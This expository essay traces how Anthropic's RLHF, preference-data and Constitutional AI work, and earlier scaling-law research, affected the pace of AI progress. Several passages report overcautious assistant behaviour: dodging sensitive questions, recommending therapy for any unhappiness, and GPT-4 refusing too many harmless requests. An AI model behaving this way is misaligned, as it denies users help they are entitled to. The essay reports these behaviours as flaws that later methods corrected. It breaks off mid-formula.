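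Preference models are poor at telling very good answers apart because their training data contains few of them. The weekly updates were meant to fix this. Anthropic trained the best RLHF model it could, had crowd workers compare its replies, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. It then trained a new preference model and a new assistant on the combined data, and repeated the process. As the replies improved, choosing between them became harder. The final preference model agreed with the workers on 74% of comparisons from the first stage but only 67% of those from the weekly stage.

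To check whether the gain came only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons, one on about 44,000 from the first stage and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowd workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. This supports collecting comparisons from better models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updating, because a third of the mixture came from the second stage, where the team just picked the best of several replies.

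Developers had worried that making a model better behaved would make it worse at everything else, an effect known as the alignment tax. The December paper had already found that the assistant prompt made small models write worse code and the two largest write better code. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern after RLHF. On seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the smaller models lost accuracy. Without worked examples, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a trivia test. With worked examples, they did about as well as before.

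RLHF modestly raised the scores of large coding models. A coding model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF models when its prompt included a couple of examples. Small models' scores may also have fallen for a reason other than size. Almost all the comparisons concerned text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference model may have judged smaller models' writing badly.

Bai and colleagues also found that during RLHF, the gain in the preference model's score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of D_KL between the assistant and the model it started as, so doubling the gain meant about four times as much divergence. They suggested that developers might use this relation to train a small model and predict from it how well a large one would do after RLHF.

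### Who else had the method, and when

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models. The team trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, using 5,000 human comparisons. People preferred the result to the original model's writing 86% of the time. The team also trained the model to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons.

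This project already included online updating. The team kept collecting comparisons during training and refitted the reward model 19 times. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred this version 71% of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) scaled the work up to 6.7 billion parameters and switched to sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. Anthropic's weekly cycle was more a version of this procedure than a new one, although Anthropic applied it to open-ended conversation and ran a controlled test of the result.

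Google took a different approach. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) described FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. Without worked examples, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests. FLAN used no human preferences. Google's chatbot LaMDA, described in *LaMDA* (2022), did use human judgements, but people rated single answers instead of comparing two, and Google trained the model on the ratings with supervised methods.

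OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, meanwhile applied human feedback to factual questions. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that searches the web before answering and learns from demonstrations and comparisons. DeepMind's *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a model that backs up its answers with quotations. DeepMind reported using a reward model both to choose among GopherCite's answers and to train it by reinforcement learning. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) later introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

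| Submitted | System | Laboratory | Role of human judgements | Signs of when the work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | GPT-2 for style and summaries | OpenAI | Comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning | Prototype in mid-2017, larger team from 2018 |
| September 2020 | Reddit summariser | OpenAI | Same | Continued the 2019 project |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | None | Started from the pretrained model behind LaMDA |
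| December 2021 | Prompted assistant | Anthropic | Preference models, no reinforcement learning | Anthropic founded in 2021 |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | OpenAI | Demonstrations and comparisons | Former OpenAI colleagues suggested the project |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | Ratings, supervised training | Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | Demonstrations, comparisons, reinforcement learning | Probably late 2020 or early 2021 |
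| March 2022 | GopherCite | DeepMind | Ratings, reward model, reinforcement learning | After a senior researcher moved from OpenAI |
| April 2022 | Helpful and harmless assistant | Anthropic | Comparisons, preference model, reinforcement learning | Feedback interface in use by December 2021 |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | Reward models, reinforcement learning | After GopherCite |

The date for InstructGPT is an inference. OpenAI's human-feedback team turned to products after finishing the summarising work, around the time Paul Christiano left at the start of 2021. When OpenAI trained the published models, customers were already using earlier versions trained only on demonstrations, and Ouyang and colleagues took training prompts from those customers.

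Anthropic and OpenAI were building RLHF assistants at the same time. By December 2021, Anthropic had an interface for collecting feedback and was training preference models. Its April 2022 paper appeared a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

### Tracing the people

The OpenAI and Anthropic papers were not independent discoveries, because both teams had learned the method at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers, and Tom Brown co-wrote the first. At Anthropic, Amodei led the work on the reinforcement learning system that Bai and colleagues used, and Brown led the engineering. Bai and colleagues wrote that they were following Stiennon and colleagues' approach.

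Researchers at the two companies also continued to comment on each other's drafts. Anthropic's December paper thanks Jan Leike, who had taken over OpenAI's human-feedback team, and Jeff Wu, an author of both earlier OpenAI papers, for comments. Its April paper thanks both of them again, along with Christiano. *WebGPT* credits Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project and Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy, and thanks Jared Kaplan, who led both Anthropic papers, for comments. Each company probably knew roughly what the other was doing before the work was published.

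Geoffrey Irving connects DeepMind's work to OpenAI's. He joined OpenAI in 2017, started its larger team on fine-tuning language models in 2018 and was an author of the 2019 paper. He then left for DeepMind, where he was an author of the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. DeepMind might have applied RLHF to language models without him, since its researchers had worked with Christiano's group on the first RLHF results in 2017. But because DeepMind was a partner in that original work, this would still not have been an independent discovery.

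Eight of the ten rows in the table come from OpenAI or from laboratories that members of its human-feedback team had joined or founded. The other two are Google's, and neither used reinforcement learning. The long list of people thanked in *LaMDA* includes no one who wrote OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers. Google had the staff, the computing power and a chatbot it wanted to improve, and it chose ratings and supervised training. This is some evidence that, without OpenAI's early work, large laboratories would have spent longer on other methods. We can infer little from it about Anthropic's contribution, because OpenAI's work was already in print by 2022.

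At least one other group also discovered the method independently, on a small scale. Ziegler and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues had, at about the same time, trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries and optimised against it with reinforcement learning. Böhm and colleagues used ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. Other researchers had already used human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems. The idea would have been available without OpenAI, though none of these groups seems to have been close to applying it to a model the size of GPT-3.

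### What Anthropic brought forward

For the core method, the counterfactual speed-up from Anthropic's April 2022 paper is close to zero. Anyone who wanted to train an assistant with RLHF could have followed InstructGPT, which came out a month earlier, or the summarising work of 2020. Anthropic did not release its own assistant publicly until 2023, so before then rivals could learn only from its papers and data. The paper may have given them more confidence in the method, since it reported that RLHF also worked at a second company, on a 52-billion-parameter model and with a different procedure. Any such effect was probably small, because OpenAI was already selling models trained with RLHF.

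Anthropic's founding could have delayed RLHF slightly, since Amodei and Brown might otherwise have helped OpenAI finish InstructGPT sooner.

Anthropic's research may have made some of the additions arrive sooner. Context distillation, for example, has no precursor in the table. The obvious substitute was to keep the prompt, which contractors slightly preferred anyway, and accept the extra computation. A developer could also have generated answers with the prompt and fine-tuned the model on them without it. This is a less exact version of context distillation, and researchers who already knew how to train one model on another's outputs would probably have found it within a year or so.

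Preference-model pretraining also resembled other researchers' work. Askell and colleagues considered Delphi, a model trained on many kinds of ethical judgement, the most similar, and saw a resemblance to the instruction tuning used for FLAN. Because the technique helped most when comparisons were scarce, a company that could afford to buy tens of thousands of them lost little by skipping it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT without it.

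The result about large models also removed a reason to hesitate over RLHF. OpenAI had found that RLHF lowered its models' scores on some tests and had mixed ordinary pretraining text into the process to prevent this. Anthropic's results suggested that large enough models would not need this fix. Any laboratory that applied RLHF to a model above about 10 billion parameters and ran the standard tests could have learned the same thing, so Anthropic's lead was probably a matter of months.

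These contributions did little to speed up AI progress. Suppose context distillation, preference-model pretraining and the evidence about large models together raised its pace by 1%, and rivals would have needed a year to catch up. The speed-up would be 0.01 × 365 days, or less than four days. Even 1% looks high, because OpenAI built InstructGPT and then ChatGPT without depending on any of the three.

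### The public dataset

Anthropic's most widely used contribution was probably its data. Bai and colleagues released the helpfulness comparisons with their paper and promised the harmlessness comparisons later. They complained that few alignment researchers published such data, and argued that the usual worry about releasing language models did not apply to releasing the data. They thought companies should keep alignment data separate from commercial data, so that commercial secrecy would not extend to alignment data.

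Meta used both Anthropic's dataset and context distillation for Llama 2, its family of open models released in July 2023. It trained its first reward models on public comparisons, including Anthropic's, while still collecting its own. For safety, it put an instruction to behave responsibly in front of risky requests, kept the resulting answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. This simpler version of context distillation trains the model on sampled answers instead of matching the probabilities it produces with the instruction present.

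Researchers also used the dataset to test new methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method was much simpler to run than standard RLHF and matched or beat it on summaries and on single-turn dialogue, which was tested with Anthropic's comparisons. Developers of open models, who often couldn't pay for human judgements, also used the dataset to train their own reward models.

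All of this is follow-on work. How long the same developers would have waited without the dataset depends on what else they could have used. OpenAI had published 64,832 comparisons of summaries in 2020, which would have been enough to develop and test Direct Preference Optimization but teach a model little about holding a conversation. Votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange were free, and Anthropic had itself used them in 2021. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a ready-made collection of Reddit votes, appeared in early 2023, and *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) still used it. In April 2023, a volunteer project called OpenAssistant released ranked conversations, a closer substitute for Anthropic's dataset.

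By those dates, the dataset came out ten months to a year before its replacements. It probably saved less time than that, because the people who built the later datasets knew that Anthropic's existed and had less reason to hurry.

A company could also have paid for its own comparisons. If each of the 162,000 comparisons took a worker three minutes, including the time to write a message, the whole set took about 8,100 hours, or roughly $160,000 at $20 an hour. The weekly stage produced 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks. At that rate the whole set would have taken about 37 weeks, and hiring more workers would have shortened that. Anthropic relied on a small group of workers. When the team chose whom to keep, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data.

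The data was not especially refined either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, whereas OpenAI had reported 77% for its summaries. Bai and colleagues also described a flaw in their harmlessness data. Because workers had chosen the more harmful reply at each turn, the models learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good response to a harmful request. For a time, the assistant answered any mention of unhappiness by recommending therapy. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead, which may have saved some developers from repeating the mistake.

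Meta went on to collect more than a million comparisons of its own, so the dataset saved it at most the weeks or months before that data arrived. A university group without $160,000 to spend might have waited most of a year for conversations of similar quality, or worked on summaries in the meantime. The dataset probably sped up academic research on RLHF more than work at the companies training the largest models, and those companies have the most influence on when AI as a whole reaches a given level.

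## Constitutional AI and training on AI feedback

In December 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a model makes many of the comparisons used in RLHF. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels identifying them. They used a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. Yuntao Bai had also led Anthropic's April 2022 paper on RLHF.

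Constitutional AI combines training on AI feedback with a written constitution. Several groups had come close to training on AI feedback by 2022, while the origin of the written constitution is easier to trace.

### How the method works

Anthropic's April 2022 assistant tended to dodge sensitive questions, because crowd workers had rewarded it for refusing. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline a harmful request and explain why. They also wanted to change its behaviour without collecting new human comparisons each time.

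Anthropic's team started with a model that the company had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it would answer almost any request. They gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The team then told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it without the harm. In the new version, the model called the break-in an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model critiqued and rewrote its answer four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random.

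Crowd workers had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. Four revisions for each of the 182,831 prompts gave the team about 731,000 revised answers. The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh pretrained model on these model-written revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful.

Reinforcement learning came next. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of the 182,831 prompts, and a pretrained language model, the feedback model, compared them. It received the conversation, one of 16 principles written for this stage, and the two answers as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The team read off the probabilities p(A) and p(B) that the feedback model gave to the two letters, and rescaled them to add up to one:

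t = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A preference model then learned to score answers so that the usual RLHF formula gave back t, the feedback model's probability that A was better than B. If t is 0.7, A should score about 0.85 points more than B, because ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A crowd worker's choice would have recorded only that the worker preferred A. When the team rounded the feedback model's probabilities to 0 or 1, which also keeps only the preferred answer, the results were much worse.

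In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It was then almost certain of nearly every choice, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. The team fixed this by keeping t between 0.4 and 0.6, so the target scores never differed by more than about 0.4 points.

The preference model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the feedback model supplied 57% of all the comparisons. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. People still wrote the principles, some of the prompts and a few worked examples, and decided what counted as helpful.

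### What the experiment showed

Crowd workers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of Anthropic's assistants. Among the 52-billion-parameter models, they judged the assistant trained on AI feedback significantly less harmful than one trained on human comparisons for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. It almost never dodged a question. If trained too long, it became preachy or added stock reassurances to most of its answers.

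Bai and colleagues also tested whether models could judge answers. They used 438 pairs of answers, 217 new and deliberately hard, in which one answer was more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models picked the better answer more often, especially when they reasoned first. At 52 billion parameters, they were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that bigger models would match them.

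The comparison between the two assistants was confounded. The workers who judged them were told that when two answers were both harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question. The assistant trained on human feedback had learned from comparisons made under older instructions that favoured refusals, so it lost points for behaviour its training data had rewarded. The two assistants also began reinforcement learning from different models. The result shows that AI feedback was good enough to build an assistant that people liked, but it leaves open whether a model judges as well as a person.

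Adding principles to the constitution did not raise the harmlessness score, although it made the revised answers more varied. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. So the method's most distinctive features, the list of principles and the self-criticism, added little to the measured harmlessness of the revisions.

### Work that came before

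The idea that AI could help people judge AI dates from at least 2018. That year, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published proposals for training models on questions too hard for an unaided person to judge. One proposal was to have two models debate in front of a human judge. Amodei took the idea of AI-assisted judging to Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, who led the debate proposal, took it to DeepMind.

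In February 2022, DeepMind published a study in which one language model wrote questions meant to provoke offensive replies from another, and a classifier flagged the offensive ones. This was a precursor to the model-written prompts in *Constitutional AI*. Ethan Perez, who led the study, had joined Anthropic by December and co-wrote *Constitutional AI*.

OpenAI came closer in June 2022 with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, which describes models that write criticisms of an answer to help human labellers find its flaws. Labellers with this help found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, and they edited only 15.3% of the model-written criticisms they used. Bai and colleagues called this and similar work "very similar to our supervised constitutional step". But people still judged the answers in OpenAI's work, and the criticisms were meant to help them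 judge better.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, published in September 2022, used written rules before Constitutional AI did. DeepMind listed things Sparrow should not do, asked people to judge whether its answers broke these rules, and trained a model to predict their judgements. Bai and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance and noted that DeepMind had designed its rules carefully, while their own were ad hoc. Meanwhile, a Stanford-led group used GPT-3's judgements as the reward for training small agents to play negotiation games, in a paper for a conference with a September 2022 submission deadline. This was effectively reinforcement learning from AI feedback, although the paper did not use that name or involve a chatbot.

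By the end of 2022, other researchers had published or submitted every component of the method. Anthropic was the first to train a chat assistant on a model's comparisons of answers, and Google researchers later credited it with being first.

The groups also knew one another. Bai and colleagues thanked Christiano for discussions and Maja Trebacz, one of Sparrow's developers, for comments on a draft. As with RLHF, the precursors are therefore weaker evidence of independent discovery than one would expect from their number.

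### From Self-Instruct to GPT-4

Researchers led from the University of Washington submitted *Self-Instruct* five days after Anthropic's paper. They gave GPT-3 175 example tasks written by people, had it write tens of thousands more with answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. They could not have done this in five days, so they arrived independently at the part of Constitutional AI in which a model writes its own training data. *Self-Instruct* used no comparisons, preference model or reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence of when someone else would have used preferences generated by a model.

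OpenAI's GPT-4 is better evidence on that point. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes "rule-based reward models". A person writes a rubric, such as a multiple-choice question about whether an answer is a polite refusal, is an evasive refusal, or contains forbidden content. GPT-4 classifies the answer by the rubric, and the classification determines an extra reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded refusals of harmful requests and penalised refusals of safe ones.

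OpenAI also had GPT-4 make comparisons to reduce false statements. GPT-4 answered a question, listed any invented facts in its answer, and rewrote the answer without them. If GPT-4 found no invented facts in the new answer, OpenAI kept both answers as a pair, with the new one marked as better. Otherwise GPT-4 tried again, up to five times. This is close to Anthropic's cycle of critique and revision, although OpenAI used the results to train its reward model.

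The launch version of GPT-4 dates from 10 March 2023, 85 days after Constitutional AI appeared. In that time, OpenAI could have read about the method, built its own version, written rubrics and trained GPT-4 on them. But it had been preparing GPT-4's release since August 2022, and it cited both Sparrow and Constitutional AI as sources for the rubric method, so it may well have started this work before December 2022. If so, its work was partly independent of Constitutional AI, and the technique speed-up for AI feedback at OpenAI was at most about three months and perhaps zero.

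OpenAI first published a full account of its rule-based rewards in 2024, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. The rewards improved safety without causing many needless refusals, left scores on common capability tests unchanged, and needed less human-labelled data than a baseline trained on human judgements. The paper's November 2024 version came out 20 months after GPT-4. Without the few paragraphs on the method in the GPT-4 report, OpenAI would appear to have followed Anthropic by almost two years.

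### Google's comparison with human feedback

The direct test of AI feedback against human feedback came from Google. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first published in September 2023, pointed out that Anthropic had not compared the two. They trained one set of models on human comparisons and another on comparisons by PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, and then had people judge the answers. The version they presented at a conference in 2024 covered three tasks:

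| Task | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | How often people preferred it to the supervised model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | How often people preferred it to the supervised model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Share of answers that people judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were within the margin of error, and people who compared the two kinds of model directly had no clear preference. But AI feedback's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

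The human comparisons for the conversation tasks came from Anthropic's public dataset. The known flaw in that dataset's harmlessness data may explain some of AI feedback's lead. Training on a mix of human and AI comparisons worked no better than training on human comparisons alone.

The quality of the labels depended heavily on the size of the judging model. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model matched human choices 78% of the time, a smaller one 73.8%, and the smallest 62.7%. People agree with one another on 73–77% of such comparisons. Lee and colleagues trained only models of the smallest size, so in the main experiments the labels came from a much stronger model than the one being trained. But AI feedback also helped on summaries when the judging model was no larger than the model being trained. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time.

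### What eight and a half months can tell us

Google's study appeared eight and a half months after Constitutional AI, but that gap is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the technique speed-up.

The true speed-up could be longer because Google's study built on Anthropic's work. Lee and colleagues credited Anthropic with introducing the idea, wrote that earlier work on rewards from language models had inspired theirs, and used Anthropic's data. Without Constitutional AI, they or somebody else might have run the experiment in 2024, which would make the speed-up more than a year.

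The speed-up could also be shorter, because Google would not necessarily have been next. If OpenAI would have trained GPT-4 on its rubrics anyway and described them in March 2023, the speed-up was about three months. Google may also have used AI feedback privately before its September study, and other researchers may have dropped similar projects once they saw Anthropic's. Google's study compared AI feedback with human feedback on three tasks, but a company can use AI feedback without first proving that the two are equal.

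Christiano's recollections are some evidence of what OpenAI would have done. In the comments under his January 2023 essay, he wrote that his group had specifically discussed a later stage at which developers would use a model's predictions of human judgements instead of collecting new labels. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, so these discussions took place almost two years before Constitutional AI.

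However, he wrote this after Anthropic's paper had appeared, and he knew of the work, since the team had thanked him for discussions. He was also arguing that other people would have developed RLHF without him, and his recollection supports that argument, so it deserves some caution. The 2018 proposals still make it believable. He described a possibility that depended on better models, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had a project or a date in mind. His account is good evidence that people at OpenAI had the idea, but weak evidence of when they would have acted on it.

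The idea he remembered also differed slightly from Constitutional AI, because a model that predicts what people would choose needs no constitution. Lee and colleagues did something close to this when they asked PaLM 2 which answer was better and checked how often it agreed with people.

### Who adopted what

Later work adopted different parts of Constitutional AI. *Dromedary*, a model that researchers at IBM and several universities described in May 2023, was one of the earliest follow-ups. The team wrote 16 principles, partly inspired by Anthropic's, had a pretrained LLaMA model answer questions by following them, and fine-tuned the model on its answers. They used no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues had predicted that the supervised half of their method would be the easiest to copy, and warned that this would make it easier to train models for harmful purposes.

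In its December 2023 report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), Google described Constitutional AI as a loose inspiration for how it produced training data on harmful requests. A language model revised answers and chose between candidates, using versions of Google's own content policy in place of the constitution. Most of the training was ordinary RLHF with human raters, and Constitutional AI was an addition to the safety training.

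The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 that it had used the constitutional AI approach for general questions, where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek-V3 itself provided the feedback by voting on the quality of answers. DeepSeek reported that this clearly improved the model's results on tests that depend on judgement.

Google and DeepSeek used the same name for different things. Google adopted the written text and the revisions, while DeepSeek mainly adopted the use of a model as judge. By December 2024, DeepSeek could have learned to use a model this way from Google's study or from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Meta published in January 2024. In Meta's method, a model scores its own answers and trains on the resulting preferences, over several rounds. Without Anthropic, DeepSeek would probably have used the same method under another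 name.

| Date | Work | Developer | What the model did | Relation to Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Red-teaming study | DeepMind | Wrote questions to provoke another model | Precursor of model-written prompts |
| June 2022 | Self-critiquing models | OpenAI | Criticised answers to help human judges | Precursor of critique and revision |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | Predicted people's judgements of written rules | Precursor of the constitution |
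| December 2022 | Constitutional AI | Anthropic | Revised and compared answers by written principles | – |
| December 2022 | Self-Instruct | University of Washington and others | Wrote tasks and answers | Twin for training data only |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Graded answers by rubric, made comparison pairs | Follow-on, perhaps partly a twin |
| May 2023 | Dromedary | IBM and universities | Answered under 16 principles | Follow-on |
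| September 2023 | RLAIF study | Google | Compared answers in place of people | Follow-on |
| December 2023 | Gemini | Google | Revised and chose answers by company policy | Named adoption |
| January 2024 | Self-rewarding models | Meta | Scored its own answers | Follow-on |
| November 2024 | Rule-based rewards | OpenAI | Graded answers by detailed rules | Follow-on to GPT-4's method |
| December 2024 | Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | Learned safety policies and reasoned about them | Follow-on |
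| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Voted on its own answers | Named adoption |

The origins of the written constitution are easier to trace. Anthropic coined the name and published the first one, though the constitution it published for Claude in May 2023 included principles adapted from Sparrow's rules. Anthropic's feedback model had used the principles to label answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment went further by training models to recall the text of its safety policies and reason about them before answering.

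Large companies already had content policies and written guidelines for their labellers, so giving such a document to a model was a small step. GPT-4's rubrics show that OpenAI had done this by March 2023. Anthropic deserves most of the credit for treating the document as a public statement of how a model should behave. That may matter a good deal for transparency, but it probably does little to speed up AI progress.

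### Cost against example

Reviewers usually explain AI feedback by the price of human labels, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. If a model can supply expensive labels for a tenth of the price, somebody will try it. But the saving was modest for a large company. At three minutes a comparison and $20 an hour, Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $183,000 from people and $18,000 from a model. The $165,000 difference is small beside the cost of training a leading model.

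Time and control probably mattered more. Collecting the same comparisons at Anthropic's 2022 pace would have taken about 42 weeks without extra workers. A developer who changes a rule can have a model relabel everything without training new workers. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its rubrics. After ordinary RLHF, GPT-4 still behaved badly where the instructions to labellers had been vague, and it refused too many harmless requests. OpenAI would have had these problems without Anthropic.

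Better models also made the idea easier to discover. Google's tests showed that small models are poor judges, but by 2023 anyone could ask ChatGPT to compare two answers and see that it did fairly well. Researchers soon published studies in which it labelled text better than crowd workers. Christiano said that some techniques meant to follow RLHF had needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. If model quality was the obstacle to AI feedback, several laboratories would have had good enough models at about the same time.

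The case for Anthropic's influence is that it gave others an example to follow, by showing that crowd workers liked an assistant trained on a model's judgments of harm. Others had reason to doubt the approach, since training a model on another model's opinions sounds circular and, as Lee and colleagues warned, can pass on and amplify the judging model's biases. OpenAI and DeepMind had published work in 2022 that used models to assist human judges or predict their verdicts, and both could reasonably have continued in that direction. Anthropic's being a safety company may have made the approach more respectable, though this is a guess, and GPT-4's rubrics suggest that OpenAI needed little persuading. The effect was probably larger on academics and developers of open models, who took up the supervised half of Constitutional AI within months.

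Three to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of how much sooner AI feedback came into use because of Anthropic's research, with a real chance that the speed-up was zero at OpenAI and more than a year for some smaller groups. Google and Meta were still training their main reward models on human comparisons in 2023, so having the technique sooner cannot have made AI progress much faster during those months. If progress was 2% faster for six months, the overall speed-up was about four days, and if it was 5% faster for a full year, 18 days.

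AI feedback later became more important than these percentages imply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its spread from preference labels to testing models and to rubric-based rewards for tasks whose answers no program can check. But Anthropic's paper brought those later uses forward only if OpenAI and Google would otherwise still have lacked AI feedback when the uses became valuable, which is hard to believe given GPT-4.

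## Scaling laws before and after Anthropic's founding

Scaling laws predate Anthropic, unlike AI feedback, which was the company's own work. The best-known paper on them came from OpenAI in January 2020, about a year before some of its authors left to start Anthropic. Other groups had already measured similar laws, and DeepMind later showed that part of OpenAI's advice was wrong.

### Learning curves at Baidu and MIT

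In the early 1990s, theorists predicted that a model's error would fall as a power law in the amount of training data, usually with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained language software on growing portions of a billion-word collection, and their results appear to follow such a curve. In 2016, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu, with Dario Amodei as lead author, reported the same pattern for its speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2.

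The first broad survey also came from Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of processor time to train models for four kinds of task on larger and larger portions of data. In every case the error ε followed

ε(m) = α × m^β

where m is the amount of data and α and β are constants that the team fitted to the results. The exponents were much flatter than the theorists had expected:

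| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Recognising images | −0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 50% |

A better model design or training algorithm lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope. Hestness and colleagues also found that the best size for a word-predicting model grew in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power of 0.69. They wrote that developers could use such curves to decide when to buy more data or computing power.

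But language had the flattest curves. At an exponent of −0.066, halving the error takes about 36,000 times as much data. A company could reasonably have read this as a reason to invest in speech or images instead, so the law that later encouraged OpenAI would not necessarily have encouraged others.

Two years later, a group based mainly at MIT combined data and model size in one formula. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, proposed that once a model has enough data to beat guessing, its error behaves like

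ε(m, n) = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

where n is now the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. They tested it on six collections of images and three of text. On one collection of each kind, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and its predictions for the larger runs were typically within 5%. These were small experiments, however. The largest language model had 41 million parameters and learned from 100 million words.

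### What OpenAI added

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked with Transformers, the type of model behind the GPT series. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and learned from up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the error L fell as a power of each input when the other inputs were plentiful:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)  L ∝ D^(−0.095)  L ∝ C^(−0.050)

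N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is the amount of computation. Doubling the parameters cuts the error by about 5%.

Baidu had already published a scaling exponent for data. OpenAI's main addition was the law for computation, which is what a developer pays for. The law held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, and the model's shape had little effect on performance. Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They advised increasing model size as C^0.73 and data as only C^0.27, where C is computation, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

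The OpenAI paper called the Baidu paper and a 2019 follow-up perhaps the closest work to its own. A footnote added that the MIT paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which made similar predictions, had appeared after the OpenAI work was finished. If so, the two groups reached similar results independently, though MIT's paper came out four months earlier.

A rival would have needed its own experiments to find the exponents. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for modern language models, and presented the first that does so for the data scaling law. Any large laboratory could have run these experiments, since many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

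### One budget, two answers

In March 2022, DeepMind revisited the question of how to divide a budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, each as about C^0.5. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

It has the same form as the MIT group's 2019 formula. DeepMind cites neither the MIT paper nor Baidu's, so the team may have found the form independently.

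Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why their results differed from OpenAI's. The first was the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the error. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured errors partway through, before the learning rate had fallen, so short runs appeared to perform worse than they could have. The second was that Kaplan and colleagues had relied on much smaller models, and the best way to divide a budget changes somewhat as models grow.

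GPT-3's budget shows how far apart the two rules are. OpenAI trained it with 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6 × N × D. Kaplan and colleagues' rule, with the budget in petaflop/s-days, is

N = 1.3 billion × (C / 2)^0.73

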